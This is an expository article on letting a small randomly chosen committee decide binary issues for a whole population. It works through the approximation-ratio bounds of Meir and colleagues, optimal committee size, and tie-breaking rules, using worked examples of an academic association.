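# Letting a small representative committee decide for all voters

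## What does it mean for a few voters to decide for everyone?

A representative committee is a small group whose votes settle questions for a much larger population. Examples include parliaments, boards, and panels of citizens chosen by lottery. Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' votes or preferences into decisions. One exact way to judge a committee in this field is to compare its decisions with those that a vote by everyone would have produced, and count how many more people end up with an option they did not want.

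An association of a thousand academics might have to decide in one year whether to start a new journal, where to hold its workshop, whether to raise the membership fee, and a few dozen other things. Some of these questions are impossible to foresee. An association that picked its committee in 2019 didn't know it would soon be debating whether to move its meetings online because of a pandemic. The members would have a view on most of these questions once they came up, but they won't all vote forty times a year, so they let a committee of twenty-five members vote for them. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) starts from a similar case and examines how much the other 975 lose.

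*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) cites databases that together document well over a thousand panels of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lottery, with a sharp rise since 2010. Many of these panels only advise. For example, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and the whole electorate then ratified the change in a 2018 referendum. The academics' committee has more power because its vote is final.

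### Voters as rows of zeros and ones

Meir and colleagues describe the population as a table with $n$ rows, one for each voter, and $m$ columns, one for each issue. Every issue is binary: it has exactly two possible decisions, such as yes (1) and no (0). Voter $i$'s row lists what that voter wants, so $x_{i,j}=1$ means that voter $i$ wants a yes on issue $j$. The decisions form one more row, $z$. A voter's cost is the number of issues on which $z$ differs from the voter's own row, so somebody who wanted a yes on all forty questions and got a no on eleven of them has a cost of 11. Adding up the costs of all voters gives the social cost,

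$$SC(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_{i,j}-z_j|,$$

which is the total number of disagreements between voters and decisions.

Some columns may stand for questions that nobody has thought of yet. The model only needs each voter to form a preference once the question arises.

A committee is a small group taken from the voters, or elected by them, whose votes alone decide the issues. The simplest kind is a random committee, which Meir and colleagues call $k$-sortition. A lottery in which everyone has an equal chance picks $k$ voters, who decide each issue by majority. The association can hold the lottery before it knows its agenda, since the draw doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. If $k=1$, one randomly chosen person decides everything, and if $k=n$, the committee is the whole association.

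Most research on electing committees begins with what voters think of the candidates. Meir and colleagues begin with what voters think of the decisions, and the voters in their model do not care who sits on the committee. A member who feels shut out of the association but happens to agree with everything it does has a cost of zero. (Fair representation of minorities, they say outright, is not one of their objectives.)

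### Why a vote by everyone is the benchmark

Under direct voting, every voter votes on every issue and the majority wins each one. No other set of decisions has a lower social cost. To prove this, we can swap the two sums in the formula, so that disagreements add up issue by issue instead of voter by voter. Each decision then affects only its own issue's share of the total, so we can minimise each share separately. If $n_j$ voters want a yes on issue $j$, a no produces $n_j$ disagreements and a yes produces $n-n_j$. Going with the majority gives the smaller number, so doing this on every issue minimises the total.

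For a single issue, the idea goes back to the 1960s. Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members must agree before a policy binds a community. Taylor (1969) proved Rae's answer in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. If a typical member knows nothing about future preferences and assumes that people vote independently, simple majority is the only threshold that minimises that member's chance of ending up on the losing side. This argument suits an association that cannot foresee its agenda, because its members can accept majority rule before seeing any questions. But Rae took it as settled who would take part in deciding, and with a committee that is an open question.

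The proof for many issues also assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue does not depend on the decisions about the others. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) uses pizza toppings as an example. Somebody who wants ham only if there is already pineapple doesn't know how to vote on ham until she knows whether there will be pineapple. According to the same paper, preferences are separable more often than not, even on related matters such as abortion access and welfare payments to families. *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* reports a telephone survey in Franklin County, Ohio, that found non-separable preferences among much of the public and on a wide range of issues. These findings are compatible and suggest that the assumption is tolerable for many agendas but bad for some.

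Direct voting places what Meir and colleagues call a "huge burden" on the population. If a thousand academics vote on forty questions, they have to cast 40,000 votes, ideally after some reading, while a committee of twenty-five casts 1,000. Many DAOs (online organisations that run on their members' votes) use direct democracy anyway, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes engagement declining in them because people lack the time or expertise to vote on everything.

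The benchmark, the lowest possible social cost, is what the association would get if everyone voted every time for what they really wanted. If only a hundred of the thousand members vote in a referendum, a self-selected committee of a hundred has decided, and the association has not held a direct vote in the model's sense.

### Five voters and three questions

Suppose now that the association has only five members and three questions to vote on. The questions are invented, but the pattern of ones and zeros comes from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025).

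| Voter | Start a journal? | Meet online? | Raise the fee? | Issues lost under direct voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 in total |

Each proposal has three supporters and two opponents. Direct voting passes all three, two people lose each time, and the social cost is 6.

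If D or E alone decides everything, nothing changes and the social cost stays at 6. If A decides, the journal still goes ahead, which contributes 2 to the social cost, but the other two proposals fail against the wishes of three people each, so the total rises to $2+3+3=8$. The same happens with B or C. Choosing the decider by lottery among the five therefore gives an expected social cost of $(8+8+8+6+6)/5=7.2$.

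There are ten possible committees of three voters. Three of them include both D and E, who outvote the third member, and the cost stays at 6. Six include only one of D and E, and these get one question wrong, which raises the cost to 7. The last committee is A, B and C, who reject every proposal by two votes to one, which raises the cost to 9.

| Who decides | Lowest and highest social cost | Expected social cost | Expected cost divided by 6 |
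|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| One voter by lot | 6 to 8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Three voters by lot | 6 to 9 | 6.9 | 1.15 |

Three randomly drawn voters do better on average than one, but the worst possible draw of three gives a worse result than any single voter would. Anyone who judges a lottery by its worst possible result therefore needs a measure other than expected cost.

The figures in the last column apply only to this table of preferences. To judge a procedure in general, Meir and colleagues use the approximation ratio, which is the procedure's expected social cost divided by the lowest possible social cost, calculated for the table of preferences that makes this ratio largest. A ratio of 1 is perfect. For a single random voter, the worst table has one dissenter on each issue. With five voters, the majority's choice then has a social cost of 1 per issue, and the dissenter's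 choice has a social cost of 4. The lottery picks the dissenter one time in five, so the expected social cost per issue is $\tfrac15\cdot 4+\tfrac45\cdot 1=1.6$, and the ratio is also 1.6. With $n$ voters, the same calculation gives a ratio of $2-\tfrac{2}{n}$, which is nearly 2 in a large population.

With a committee of three out of five voters, a lone dissenter does no harm because the other two members always outvote them. The split of three against two in the table is the worst case, so the approximation ratio for a committee of this size and five voters is 1.15. The ratio can be higher in larger populations, though it falls towards 1 as the committee grows.

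Baharav and colleagues use this table to illustrate Anscombe's paradox, in which decisions that each have majority support add up to a package that a majority opposes. A, B and C each lose two of the three questions under direct voting. Given a choice between passing all three proposals and rejecting all three, they would vote to reject, and they would win by three to two. Yet rejecting everything would raise the social cost to 9, because A, B and C would each have one fewer disagreement while D and E would each have three more. Extending a known rule, Baharav and colleagues show that the paradox cannot occur when the majorities average at least three quarters, but here they average only three fifths. The lowest social cost therefore means the fewest disagreements in total, and does not guarantee that most voters get their way on most questions.

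### Matching wishes and finding the correct answer

So far, a good decision has meant one that matches what people want, but that test doesn't suit every question a committee faces. It works for deciding whether to raise the fee, which depends on what the members want. But whether the firm that prints the journal is about to go bankrupt is a question of fact, and all thousand members can be wrong about it. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe a long-running debate over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. They use the term "epistemic democrats" for people who think the aim of democracy is to "track the truth".

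Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic result on voting when there is a correct answer. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and votes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and in a group of five about 68.3%.

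The same arithmetic applies to preferences. If 60% of a large population favors yes, a majority of three randomly chosen voters will also favor yes 64.8% of the time. Meir and colleagues therefore present their result as an extension of the jury theorem, in which each random member's preference is a noisy signal of what the majority wants.

The analogy has limits. If voters are wrong more often than right, a larger group does worse, and its chance of a correct decision approaches zero as it grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. This cannot happen when the aim is to match preferences, because the majority's wish is then the standard. The closeness of the vote also matters more for preferences. If the association splits 501 to 499, a small random committee will pick the less popular option nearly half the time, but this hardly matters, since the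 mistake frustrates 501 people instead of 499. A wrong answer about the printer's finances is just as expensive however close the vote was. Direct voting is also not necessarily the best procedure for such questions, since a few well-informed people might judge them more accurately than the whole membership.

Many real questions depend on both facts and preferences. For example, whether to meet online during a pandemic depends on how dangerous travel will be next spring and on how much people enjoy seeing each other.

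### What the model assumes about preferences

The model gives every issue the same weight, so losing on the workshop venue is as bad for a voter as losing on the journal. Baharav and colleagues say that voters rarely see issues this way, citing a June 2023 Pew Research study that found large partisan differences in the United States over which issues matter. Direct voting is still best if voters agree on the weights. If everyone thinks the journal matters five times as much as the fee, each disagreement about the journal counts five times, but one can still minimise disagreement on each issue separately by taking the majority's choice. This argument fails if voters weigh the issues differently.

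It fails for the same reason when some people have more at stake than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, question the link between democracy and equal power. Their formal result, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that when stakes vary, the rule with the highest total utility is a weighted majority, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. In the five-voter example, suppose the higher fee is a nuisance to most of the voters but a serious expense for A and B, who oppose it. If a loss on this issue counts as 2 for A and B and as 1 for everybody else, raising the fee causes a total loss of 4 and leaving it alone causes a total loss of 3, so the majority chooses the worse option. A more representative committee would not help, since the whole association makes the same mistake.

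Nobody in the model changes their mind, either. Flanigan and Volić contrast classical voting theory, which typically takes preferences as fixed, with deliberative democracy, where people are supposed to learn, exchange reasons and revise their views. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) reviews evidence that they do from Deliberative Polls, in which organisers interview 130 to 350 randomly chosen people, give them balanced briefing materials and a weekend of discussion, and then ask the same questions again. Participants tend to become better informed and change their opinions, though they don't normally reach unanimity.

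This creates a problem for the benchmark. Suppose a committee member reads the journal's business plan, learns that the journal will lose money, and votes against a proposal that she and most of the association used to favour. If her vote decides the outcome, the social cost goes up, because the other members still want the journal. A supporter of citizens' assemblies would say that the committee exists to make this kind of informed decision. The disagreement is about whether the table should contain the preferences people have now or the ones they would have after a weekend with the business plan. The mathematics would still work with the second kind, but a referendum among people who have not read the plan would no longer reveal the preferences in the table.

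## How close does a random committee come to a vote by everyone?

On average, a random committee comes quite close to a vote by everyone, and the size of the population hardly matters. In the worst case, a committee of 25 produces about 8% more disagreements than a full vote, and a committee of 1,001 about 1% more. For 25 members, the figure is practically the same in an association of a thousand academics as in a country of sixty million.

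To see where they come from, take a single issue on which a share $p$ of the population holds the minority view, so that $p$ is at most one half. If the committee sides with the majority, $pn$ people lose. If it sides with the minority, $(1-p)n$ people lose, which is $(1-2p)n$ more. Let $e$ be the probability that the committee picks the less popular option. The expected social cost is then $pn+e(1-2p)n$, and dividing by the lowest possible cost, $pn$, gives

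$$\text{ratio}=1+e\cdot\frac{1-2p}{p}.$$

The remaining steps are to compute $e$ for a committee of a given size and then find the $p$ that makes the ratio largest.

### One member, then three

A single random voter holds the minority view with probability $p$, so $e=p$ and the ratio is $2-2p$. It is 1.2 when the minority is 40% of the population and 1.8 when it is 10%. The worst case is again a lone dissenter, where the ratio is $2-\tfrac2n$, or 1.998 for the association of a thousand.

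Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, derive the same bound in a much more general setting, where voters and options are points in a space and a voter's dissatisfaction is the distance to the chosen option. The bound is $2-\tfrac2n$ if every voter's own position is one of the options, and up to $3-\tfrac2n$ if not. In the yes-or-no model, every voter's position is an option, because each voter's row of zeros and ones is itself a possible set of decisions. The bound of $2-\tfrac2n$ cannot be improved even in this simpler model, because a single dissenter is enough to reach it.

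A ratio of nearly 2 means very little extra disagreement in practice. When 999 members of an association agree and one doesn't, the lottery picks the dissenter one time in a thousand, so the expected number of disagreements rises from 1 to 1.998, about one more among a thousand people.

A committee of three errs only if at least two of its members hold the minority view. In a large population, the probability of exactly two is $3p^2(1-p)$ and the probability of three is $p^3$, so

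$$e=3p^2(1-p)+p^3=p^2(3-2p).$$

Putting this into the formula gives a ratio of $1+p(3-2p)(1-2p)$. The second term is zero at $p=0$, where there is no minority for the committee to side with, and at $p=\tfrac12$, where either choice leaves the same number of members in disagreement. In between, it peaks at $p=(4-\sqrt7)/6\approx0.226$, where the ratio is about 1.316. In the association, this is a split of 226 members against 774. The committee picks the wrong side about 13% of the time, and the expected number of disagreements is about 297, compared with 226 under a vote by everyone.

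Adding two members lowers the worst ratio from 2 to 1.316. The five-voter association had a worst ratio of only 1.15 with three members, partly because a minority in a group of five can't be exactly 22.6%.

### Why the number of issues drops out

These calculations cover one issue, and the association has forty. Meir and colleagues prove that this makes no difference to the worst ratio. It can't be lower with forty issues, because the forty could all split the population in the same worst possible way. It can't be higher either, because the social cost adds up issue by issue, and a ratio of two sums never exceeds the largest of the separate ratios. (A shopper who pays at most 1.3 times the list price for each item pays at most 1.3 times the list price for the basket.)

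The same people decide all forty issues, so a committee that disagrees with the majority of voters on one issue may well disagree with them on several others. This doesn't affect the argument, because the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses on each issue, whether or not the errors are correlated.

The argument needs separable preferences and an issue-by-issue vote. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) studies random panels that divide a budget among $m$ projects, where a person's dissatisfaction can depend on the whole allocation. The panel size needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to $m$.

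### The general theorem

For a random committee of any size $k$, Meir and colleagues prove that the approximation ratio is at most

$$1+\frac{6e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt k}\approx1+\frac{3.64}{\sqrt k}$$

Here $e$ is the constant 2.718…. This bound holds for any number of voters, any number of issues and any table of preferences. There is also a lower bound of about $1+\tfrac{0.317}{\sqrt k}-\tfrac2k$ for populations of at least $2(k+1)^2$. The excess over 1 therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ and no faster, so halving it takes about four times as many members.

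The proof starts with the number of committee members who hold the minority view. Drawing a committee is like drawing $k$ balls without putting any back from an urn in which a share $p$ of the balls are red, and the number of red balls follows what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. On average $pk$ members hold the minority view. For the committee to err, at least $k/2$ must, so the draw has to exceed its average by $k(\tfrac12-p)$ or more. (An even-sized committee can tie, and the upper bound allows for this by treating every tie as an error.)

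Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sample strays this far from its average. If $t=1-2p$ is the majority's lead as a share of the population, the inequality shows that the probability of error is at most $e^{-kt^2/2}$. The ratio is therefore at most

$$1+\frac tp\,e^{-kt^2/2}.$$

A larger lead makes each error more serious but also much rarer. As long as the minority is at least a sixth of the population, the proof can replace the $p$ under the fraction by $\tfrac16$ to avoid handling $p$ and $t$ together. This leaves $6t\,e^{-kt^2/2}$, whose maximum, at $t=1/\sqrt k$, gives the theorem.

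Minorities smaller than a sixth need separate treatment, because dividing by a tiny $p$ could make even a small probability of error matter. Chebyshev's inequality, though cruder, is enough to show that the excess is at most $5/k$, which is below the theorem's bound for every committee of two or more members. The one-member case is already settled.

### Why a country needs no larger a committee than a town

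The bound does not depend on the number of voters $n$. The chance of drawing thirteen or more dissenters in a committee of twenty-five depends on the share of voters who dissent, whether that is 40% of a thousand or 40% of sixty million. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

A small population helps slightly, since the lottery can't pick the same person twice. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) gives a sharper inequality, due to Serfling, that accounts for this. By that inequality, 25 members drawn from a population of 1,000 are about as reliable as 26 independent draws, and 500 members are about as reliable as 1,000 draws. The correction matters only when the committee is a sizable part of the population.

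Later research has found that the necessary committee size doesn't depend on population size in wider settings either. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) calls the bounds for binary issues "almost tight" and extends the analysis to choices among many options, where the necessary size depends on the number of options and the desired accuracy. Brustle and colleagues also obtain panel sizes that don't depend on the population and that grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error.

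All of this concerns averages over the lottery, and a particular draw can be terrible. If the association has only thirteen dissenters and all of them end up on a committee of twenty-five, they have a majority and win, so 987 people lose instead of 13. Caragiannis and colleagues cite the sociologist Engelstad, who in 1989 raised the objection that lotteries could produce a socially disastrous result. In this example, the chance of that is below one in $10^{22}$. Appointing the first twenty-five members in alphabetical order would give no such protection, because all thirteen dissenters might be among them.

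### The worst case is a fairly close vote

The worst case in the proof is a lead of around $1/\sqrt k$, which is a nearly even split when the committee is large. The following table illustrates why with calculations for the association's committee of 25 and a single issue.

| Split among the 1,000 members | Chance that the committee errs | Extra disagreements if it errs | Expected extra disagreements | Expected cost divided by lowest cost |
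|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 to 499 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.002 |
| 550 to 450 | 30% | 100 | 30 | 1.068 |
| 583 to 417 | 20% | 166 | 33 | 1.078 |
| 600 to 400 | 15% | 200 | 30 | 1.075 |
| 700 to 300 | 1.6% | 400 | 7 | 1.022 |
| 900 to 100 | under one in a million | 800 | 0 | 1.000 |

The first row is the near-tie from earlier, where errors are frequent but do little harm. In the last row, a mistake would be disastrous but almost never happens. The committee does worst between these two, where the vote is close enough for a committee of 25 to get it wrong fairly often and lopsided enough for the mistake to matter. Larger committees are reliable at smaller leads, so the worst split moves towards 50–50 and a mistake there does less harm.

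The 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union ended 51.89% to 48.11% in favor of leaving. If 1,001 randomly chosen participants had decided instead, with the same preferences, the result would have been to remain about 12% of the time. On average, the number of people across the whole electorate on the losing side would have been only 0.9% higher than in the actual referendum.

Few people who voted to leave would find this reassuring, and their objection would be reasonable. Social cost counts how many people lose, with no extra weight when they are the majority. Anyone who thinks a majority has a right to win, however narrow its lead, would judge the committee by the 12% rather than the 0.9%. By that standard no small committee is adequate, because it will be wrong almost half the time when the vote is close enough.

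### The real losses are much smaller than the theorem's bound

The constant 3.64 is far too large. For a committee of up to thirteen members, the upper bound is above 2, which is worse than what a single random voter achieves. For the association's 25-member committee, the bound is 1.73, but the worst ratio in the table above is 1.078.

A better estimate for large $k$ replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the normal distribution. The share of the committee that holds the minority view has a standard deviation of about $\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt k}$ when the vote is close, so the probability of error is about $\Phi(-t\sqrt k)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With $p$ close to one half, the excess over 1 is about $2t\,\Phi(-t\sqrt k)$. Setting $z=t\sqrt k$ turns this into

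$$\frac{2}{\sqrt k}\,z\,\Phi(-z),$$

and $z\,\Phi(-z)$ has its maximum of about 0.17 at $z\approx0.75$. The worst ratio is therefore about $1+\tfrac{0.34}{\sqrt k}$.

This makes the published upper constant almost eleven times too large. Replacing $p$ by $\tfrac16$ when the worst $p$ is near $\tfrac12$ accounts for a factor of 3, and Hoeffding's inequality accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The lower constant, 0.317, is much more accurate. Meir and colleagues get it by evaluating the same expression at $z=1$, slightly off its peak.

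The normal approximation and the direct calculation in the next table are not from their paper. The direct calculation uses exact or near-exact probabilities for a large population, with the worst $p$ found by search.

| Members | Upper bound in the theorem | $1+0.34/\sqrt k$ | Direct calculation | Minority share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.10 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 23% |
| 11 | 2.10 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 37% |
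| 25 | 1.73 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 42% |
| 101 | 1.36 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 46% |
| 1,001 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 49% |

The approximation is slightly optimistic for small committees, because their worst split is not very close to even. A committee needs about 315 members to come within 2% of a vote by everyone, and about 1,200 to come within 1%. Meir and colleagues mention two precedents for committees of roughly that size. Ancient Athens chose 1,000 of its 1,100 magistrates by lot, and Mueller, Tollison and Willett recommended committees of 1,000 in 1972.

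The theorem is still useful as a theoretical result. It was meant to establish the rate $1/\sqrt k$ with a bound that holds for every $k$, $n$ and table of preferences, and it does. But anyone who uses the bound's constant to decide how many people to invite will invite far too many.

### How large should the committee be?

If votes cost nothing, everyone should vote. Meir and colleagues therefore assume that each committee member's vote on each issue has a fixed cost $c$, in the same units as the social cost. If $c=1$, asking one person to form a view and vote on an issue is as bad as one person losing on one issue. They look for the committee size that minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is the cost of the committee's votes plus the extra disagreements compared with a vote by everyone.

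In the worst case the population is almost evenly split, so even the right decision leaves about $n/2$ people on the losing side. Multiplying this by the excess of $0.34/\sqrt k$ gives about $0.17\,n/\sqrt k$ extra disagreements per issue. The votes cost $ck$ per issue. The number of issues multiplies both parts and so doesn't affect the best size. Setting the derivative of

$$\frac{0.17\,n}{\sqrt k}+ck$$

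to zero gives

$$k=\left(\frac{0.085\,n}{c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Meir and colleagues prove the general form, that the best size is proportional to $(n/c)^{2/3}$. The 0.085 comes from the normal approximation.

With a million voters and $c=1$, each vote cast counts as much as one expected disagreement, and the best committee has about 1,900 members. On each issue, their votes count for 1,900 and their mistakes add about 3,900 expected disagreements in the worst case, for a total of 5,800. If everyone voted, there would be no mistakes and the total would be a million. A single random voter would count for 1 and could add up to 125,000 expected disagreements. With the theorem's constant in place of 0.34, the same calculation would give a committee of about 9,400 members.

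The committee's size doesn't have to be exact, since half or twice the best size raises the total by only 11 to 14%. For the association of a thousand, the formula gives 19 members, so its committee of 25 is a reasonable choice if a vote is slightly less of a nuisance than losing an issue.

The best committee size grows with the population, even though accuracy for a given committee size doesn't depend on the population. A 1% increase in disagreements affects a thousand times as many people in a population of a million as in a population of a thousand, while another committee member costs the same in both. It is therefore worth paying for more accuracy in the larger population.

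The exponent $\tfrac23$ depends on planning for the worst case, in which every issue has the lead that produces the most extra disagreements on average. An association that faces all sorts of questions will see a range of leads. If every split, from unanimous rejection to unanimous support, is equally likely, the committee is at serious risk of error only on the small fraction of issues with a lead of around $1/\sqrt k$ or less, and the average number of extra disagreements is about $n/(4k)$. Minimising $n/(4k)+ck$ then gives $k=\tfrac12\sqrt{n/c}$, or 500 members for a million voters when $c=1$.

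Auriol and Gary-Bobo (2012) also arrive at a square root in *On the optimal number of representatives*. Their earlier paper, *On Robust Constitution Design*, shows the reasoning. In it, randomly drawn representatives each incur a fixed cost to work out and report what they want. There is no correct answer to find, and the designers of the constitution have only a vague idea of how preferences vary. In the worked example, the loss from sampling shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ once the committee is large, as in the calculation with equally likely splits. The best number of representatives rises with the population and with the spread of preferences, and falls with the cost of each representative.

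The square root suits a broad mix of issues, but the two-thirds power is the more cautious choice if close questions might keep coming up, perhaps because the easy ones never reach the committee.

Real parliaments are smaller than either formula suggests when $c=1$. Revel, Lin and Halpern (2022) find in *How Many Representatives Do We Need?* that parliament sizes are on the order of the cube root of the population. Taagepera proposed a cube-root law in 1972 on different grounds, by balancing the time representatives spend talking to constituents against the time they spend talking to each other. According to Revel and colleagues, Margaritondo later found a flaw in the derivation and argued that it should have produced a square root. They also report that this line of research influenced Italy's 2020 referendum on cutting its parliament from 945 members to 600. Auriol and Gary-Bobo, who tested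 their own formula on about a hundred countries, had concluded that Italy and France had too many representatives and the United States too few.

These comparisons depend heavily on $c$. For a population of sixty million and $c=1$, the worst-case formula gives about 30,000 members. It would give 600 if one member's vote on one issue cost as much as roughly 350 disagreements. That cost would be absurd for someone who fills in a form at home, but not for a full-time legislator, who has to read files, listen to experts and bargain, and who needs an office and a salary. Legislators are also elected, and the formula covers only random committees, so we can't use it to judge how well an elected committee of the same size would do.

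## What should happen when the committee is tied?

The association's committee of 25 can't tie if everyone votes. If one member is ill, the other 24 may split twelve to twelve, which happens about 16% of the time on an issue that divides the whole membership evenly. The committee then needs a tie-breaking rule to settle the issue. A coin toss is a better rule than it looks, because it does exactly as much harm as removing another member at random. Letting the existing arrangement win every tie can do much more harm than that.

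### Why the votes alone can't settle a tie

When a vote is tied, a rule that always gives a definite result and leaves nothing to chance has to favor either a voter or an option. Suppose only two members vote, Ana for the new journal and Ben against it, and the outcome is yes. If they swap votes, there is still one vote each way, so a rule that treats voters alike must still produce a yes. But the swap also reverses every vote, so a rule that treats the two options alike must now produce a no. The same argument works for twelve against twelve.

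The classic result here is May's theorem, from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. It allows three results (yes, no and a tie) and sets four conditions:

- Every possible set of votes leads to exactly one of the three results.
- It makes no difference who cast which vote.
- If everybody reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
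- If the result is yes or a tie and somebody moves towards yes, the result becomes or stays yes.

Simple majority rule, with a tie when the votes are equal, is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Hansen (2009), in a presentation of the same title, gives a short proof. If equal votes produced a yes, reversing every vote would have to produce a no, but the number of votes on each side would be unchanged. Equal votes must therefore give a tie. By the last condition, one extra yes vote turns the tie into a yes, and further yes votes keep it a yes. The same argument applies to no votes.

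May's theorem supports majority rule but leaves ties unresolved. Committees that need an answer usually drop one of the theorem's conditions. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) describes two common ways to do this: letting the status quo win, which favors one option, and giving the chair a casting vote, which favors one voter. A coin toss favors no option or voter, because each side has the same chance of winning.

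The same difficulty arises in chess tournaments and sports leagues, and Feys (2026) proves a general result that covers these as well as voting in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*. If two contenders could trade places without changing anything in the record, a rule that separates them has to use something from outside the record, such as a coin toss, alphabetical order or a seeding fixed in advance.

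Ballots that rank several options sometimes contain enough detail to break a tie. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proposes setting aside any rankings that appear on the same number of ballots as another ranking, then breaking the tie with the most common ranking left. This method can't break a tie between two options, because the only two possible rankings are equally common and both are set aside.

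### Why a twenty-fourth member adds nothing

A random committee of $2r$ members that tosses a coin for ties decides exactly as well as one of $2r-1$ members. Adding one person to the odd committee can change the decision only if the others have split $r$ to $r-1$ and the newcomer joins the smaller side, which produces a tie.

Let $p$ again be the share of the population with the minority view. In a large population, the probability that the odd committee was about to make the wrong decision by one vote, and that the newcomer prevents it, is

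$$\binom{2r-1}{r}p^r(1-p)^{r-1}\times(1-p).$$

The probability that it was about to make the right decision by one vote, and that the newcomer prevents that, is

$$\binom{2r-1}{r}p^{r-1}(1-p)^r\times p.$$

The newcomer doesn't change the overall chance of error. The new vote turns right and wrong decisions into ties equally often, and the coin then settles half of each kind correctly.

Another argument uses no formulas and also works for small populations. Suppose one member, chosen at random, is removed from a committee of $2r$. If the committee was tied, each side is equally likely to lose a vote, so removing a member works like a coin toss. If it wasn't tied, the larger side led by at least two votes and still wins.

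Ben-Yashar (2022) proves the same equivalence in *An application of simple majority rule to a group* for committees that are looking for a correct answer. It holds even if some members are better judges than others, provided that whoever is dropped is chosen at random. This explains why research in that field tends to enlarge committees two members at a time. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan point out in *Are Two Better than One?* that the last person added matters only when the others are tied, because that person's judgement then replaces a random decision. If all members are equally skilled, the whole benefit of adding the pair comes from replacing that random decision.

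So two random members are no better than one, with a worst ratio of nearly 2, and four are no better than three. If one member of the association's committee of 25 is absent, the remaining 24 decide only as well as 23 would, so one absence does as much harm as two. It would be sensible to draw a substitute along with the committee.

### Four ways to settle a tie between two people

The choice of rule matters most when ties are frequent, and they are most frequent with two members. The comparison below was calculated for this report, for two random members of a large population. They both hold the minority view with probability $p^2$ and disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. If $q$ is the chance that the tie-breaking rule picks the less popular option, the overall chance of error is

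$$e=p^2+2p(1-p)q,$$

and the ratio of expected to lowest social cost is $1+e(1-2p)/p$, as before.

Flipping a coin to break the tie gives $q=\tfrac12$ and $e=p$, the same error as a single random voter. Asking a third random voter gives $q=p$, so the error is that of a committee of three. If the whole population votes to break the tie, $q=0$ and the error is $p^2$. If a tie keeps the status quo, the error is also $p^2$ when most people want the status quo. When most want change, $q=1$ and the error is $p^2+2p(1-p)=p(2-p)$.

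| What settles the tie | Chance of error | Ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | $p$ | $2-2p$ | 2, as $p$ approaches 0 |
| A third random voter | $p^2(3-2p)$ | $1+p(3-2p)(1-2p)$ | 1.316, at $p\approx0.226$ |
| A vote by everyone | $p^2$ | $1+p(1-2p)$ | 1.125, at $p=0.25$ |
| The status quo, if most people want change | $p(2-p)$ | $3-5p+2p^2$ | 3, as $p$ approaches 0 |

The status quo rule does worst when nearly everyone wants change, because a single opponent on the committee can block it. If 990 of the association's thousand members want to start the journal and ten don't, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the ten gets onto the committee and blocks it. This chance raises the expected number of disagreements from 10 to 29.5.

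A vote by everyone is the most accurate rule, but it can require many full votes. In its worst case, with a minority of a quarter, the two members disagree 37.5% of the time, so the association would have to hold about fifteen full votes for every forty such issues. When the population is evenly divided, half of all issues go to a full vote, and these votes achieve nothing, since the same number of people lose either way.

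A third voter seems to be the most worthwhile addition. This person only has to vote when the first two disagree, so the association gets the accuracy of a committee of three with at most 2.5 votes per issue on average.

### Should everyone vote when the result is close?

The association learns little more about its members' wishes from a vote of 13 to 12 than from a tie, so it could refer narrow results to everyone as well. The next table, also calculated here, shows the effect for a committee of 25. The last two columns assume that every split of opinion in the population is equally likely. The final column gives the average number of extra disagreements per thousand people compared with a full vote.

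| Results referred to everyone | Worst ratio | Referrals if opinion is evenly split | Average referrals | Average extra disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0% | 0% | 9.3 |
| 13–12 | 1.04 | 31% | 8% | 4.7 |
| 14–11 or closer | 1.02 | 58% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 15–10 or closer | 1.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.9 |

Calling a full vote whenever the committee splits 14–11 or closer removes about three quarters of the extra disagreements. In the association, this raises the average number of votes per issue from 25 to 175, so each disagreement avoided takes about 21 extra votes. A fixed committee of 113 members would do just as well without calling a full vote. In a population of a million, the full-vote rule would average about 154,000 votes per issue, compared with 113 for the fixed committee.

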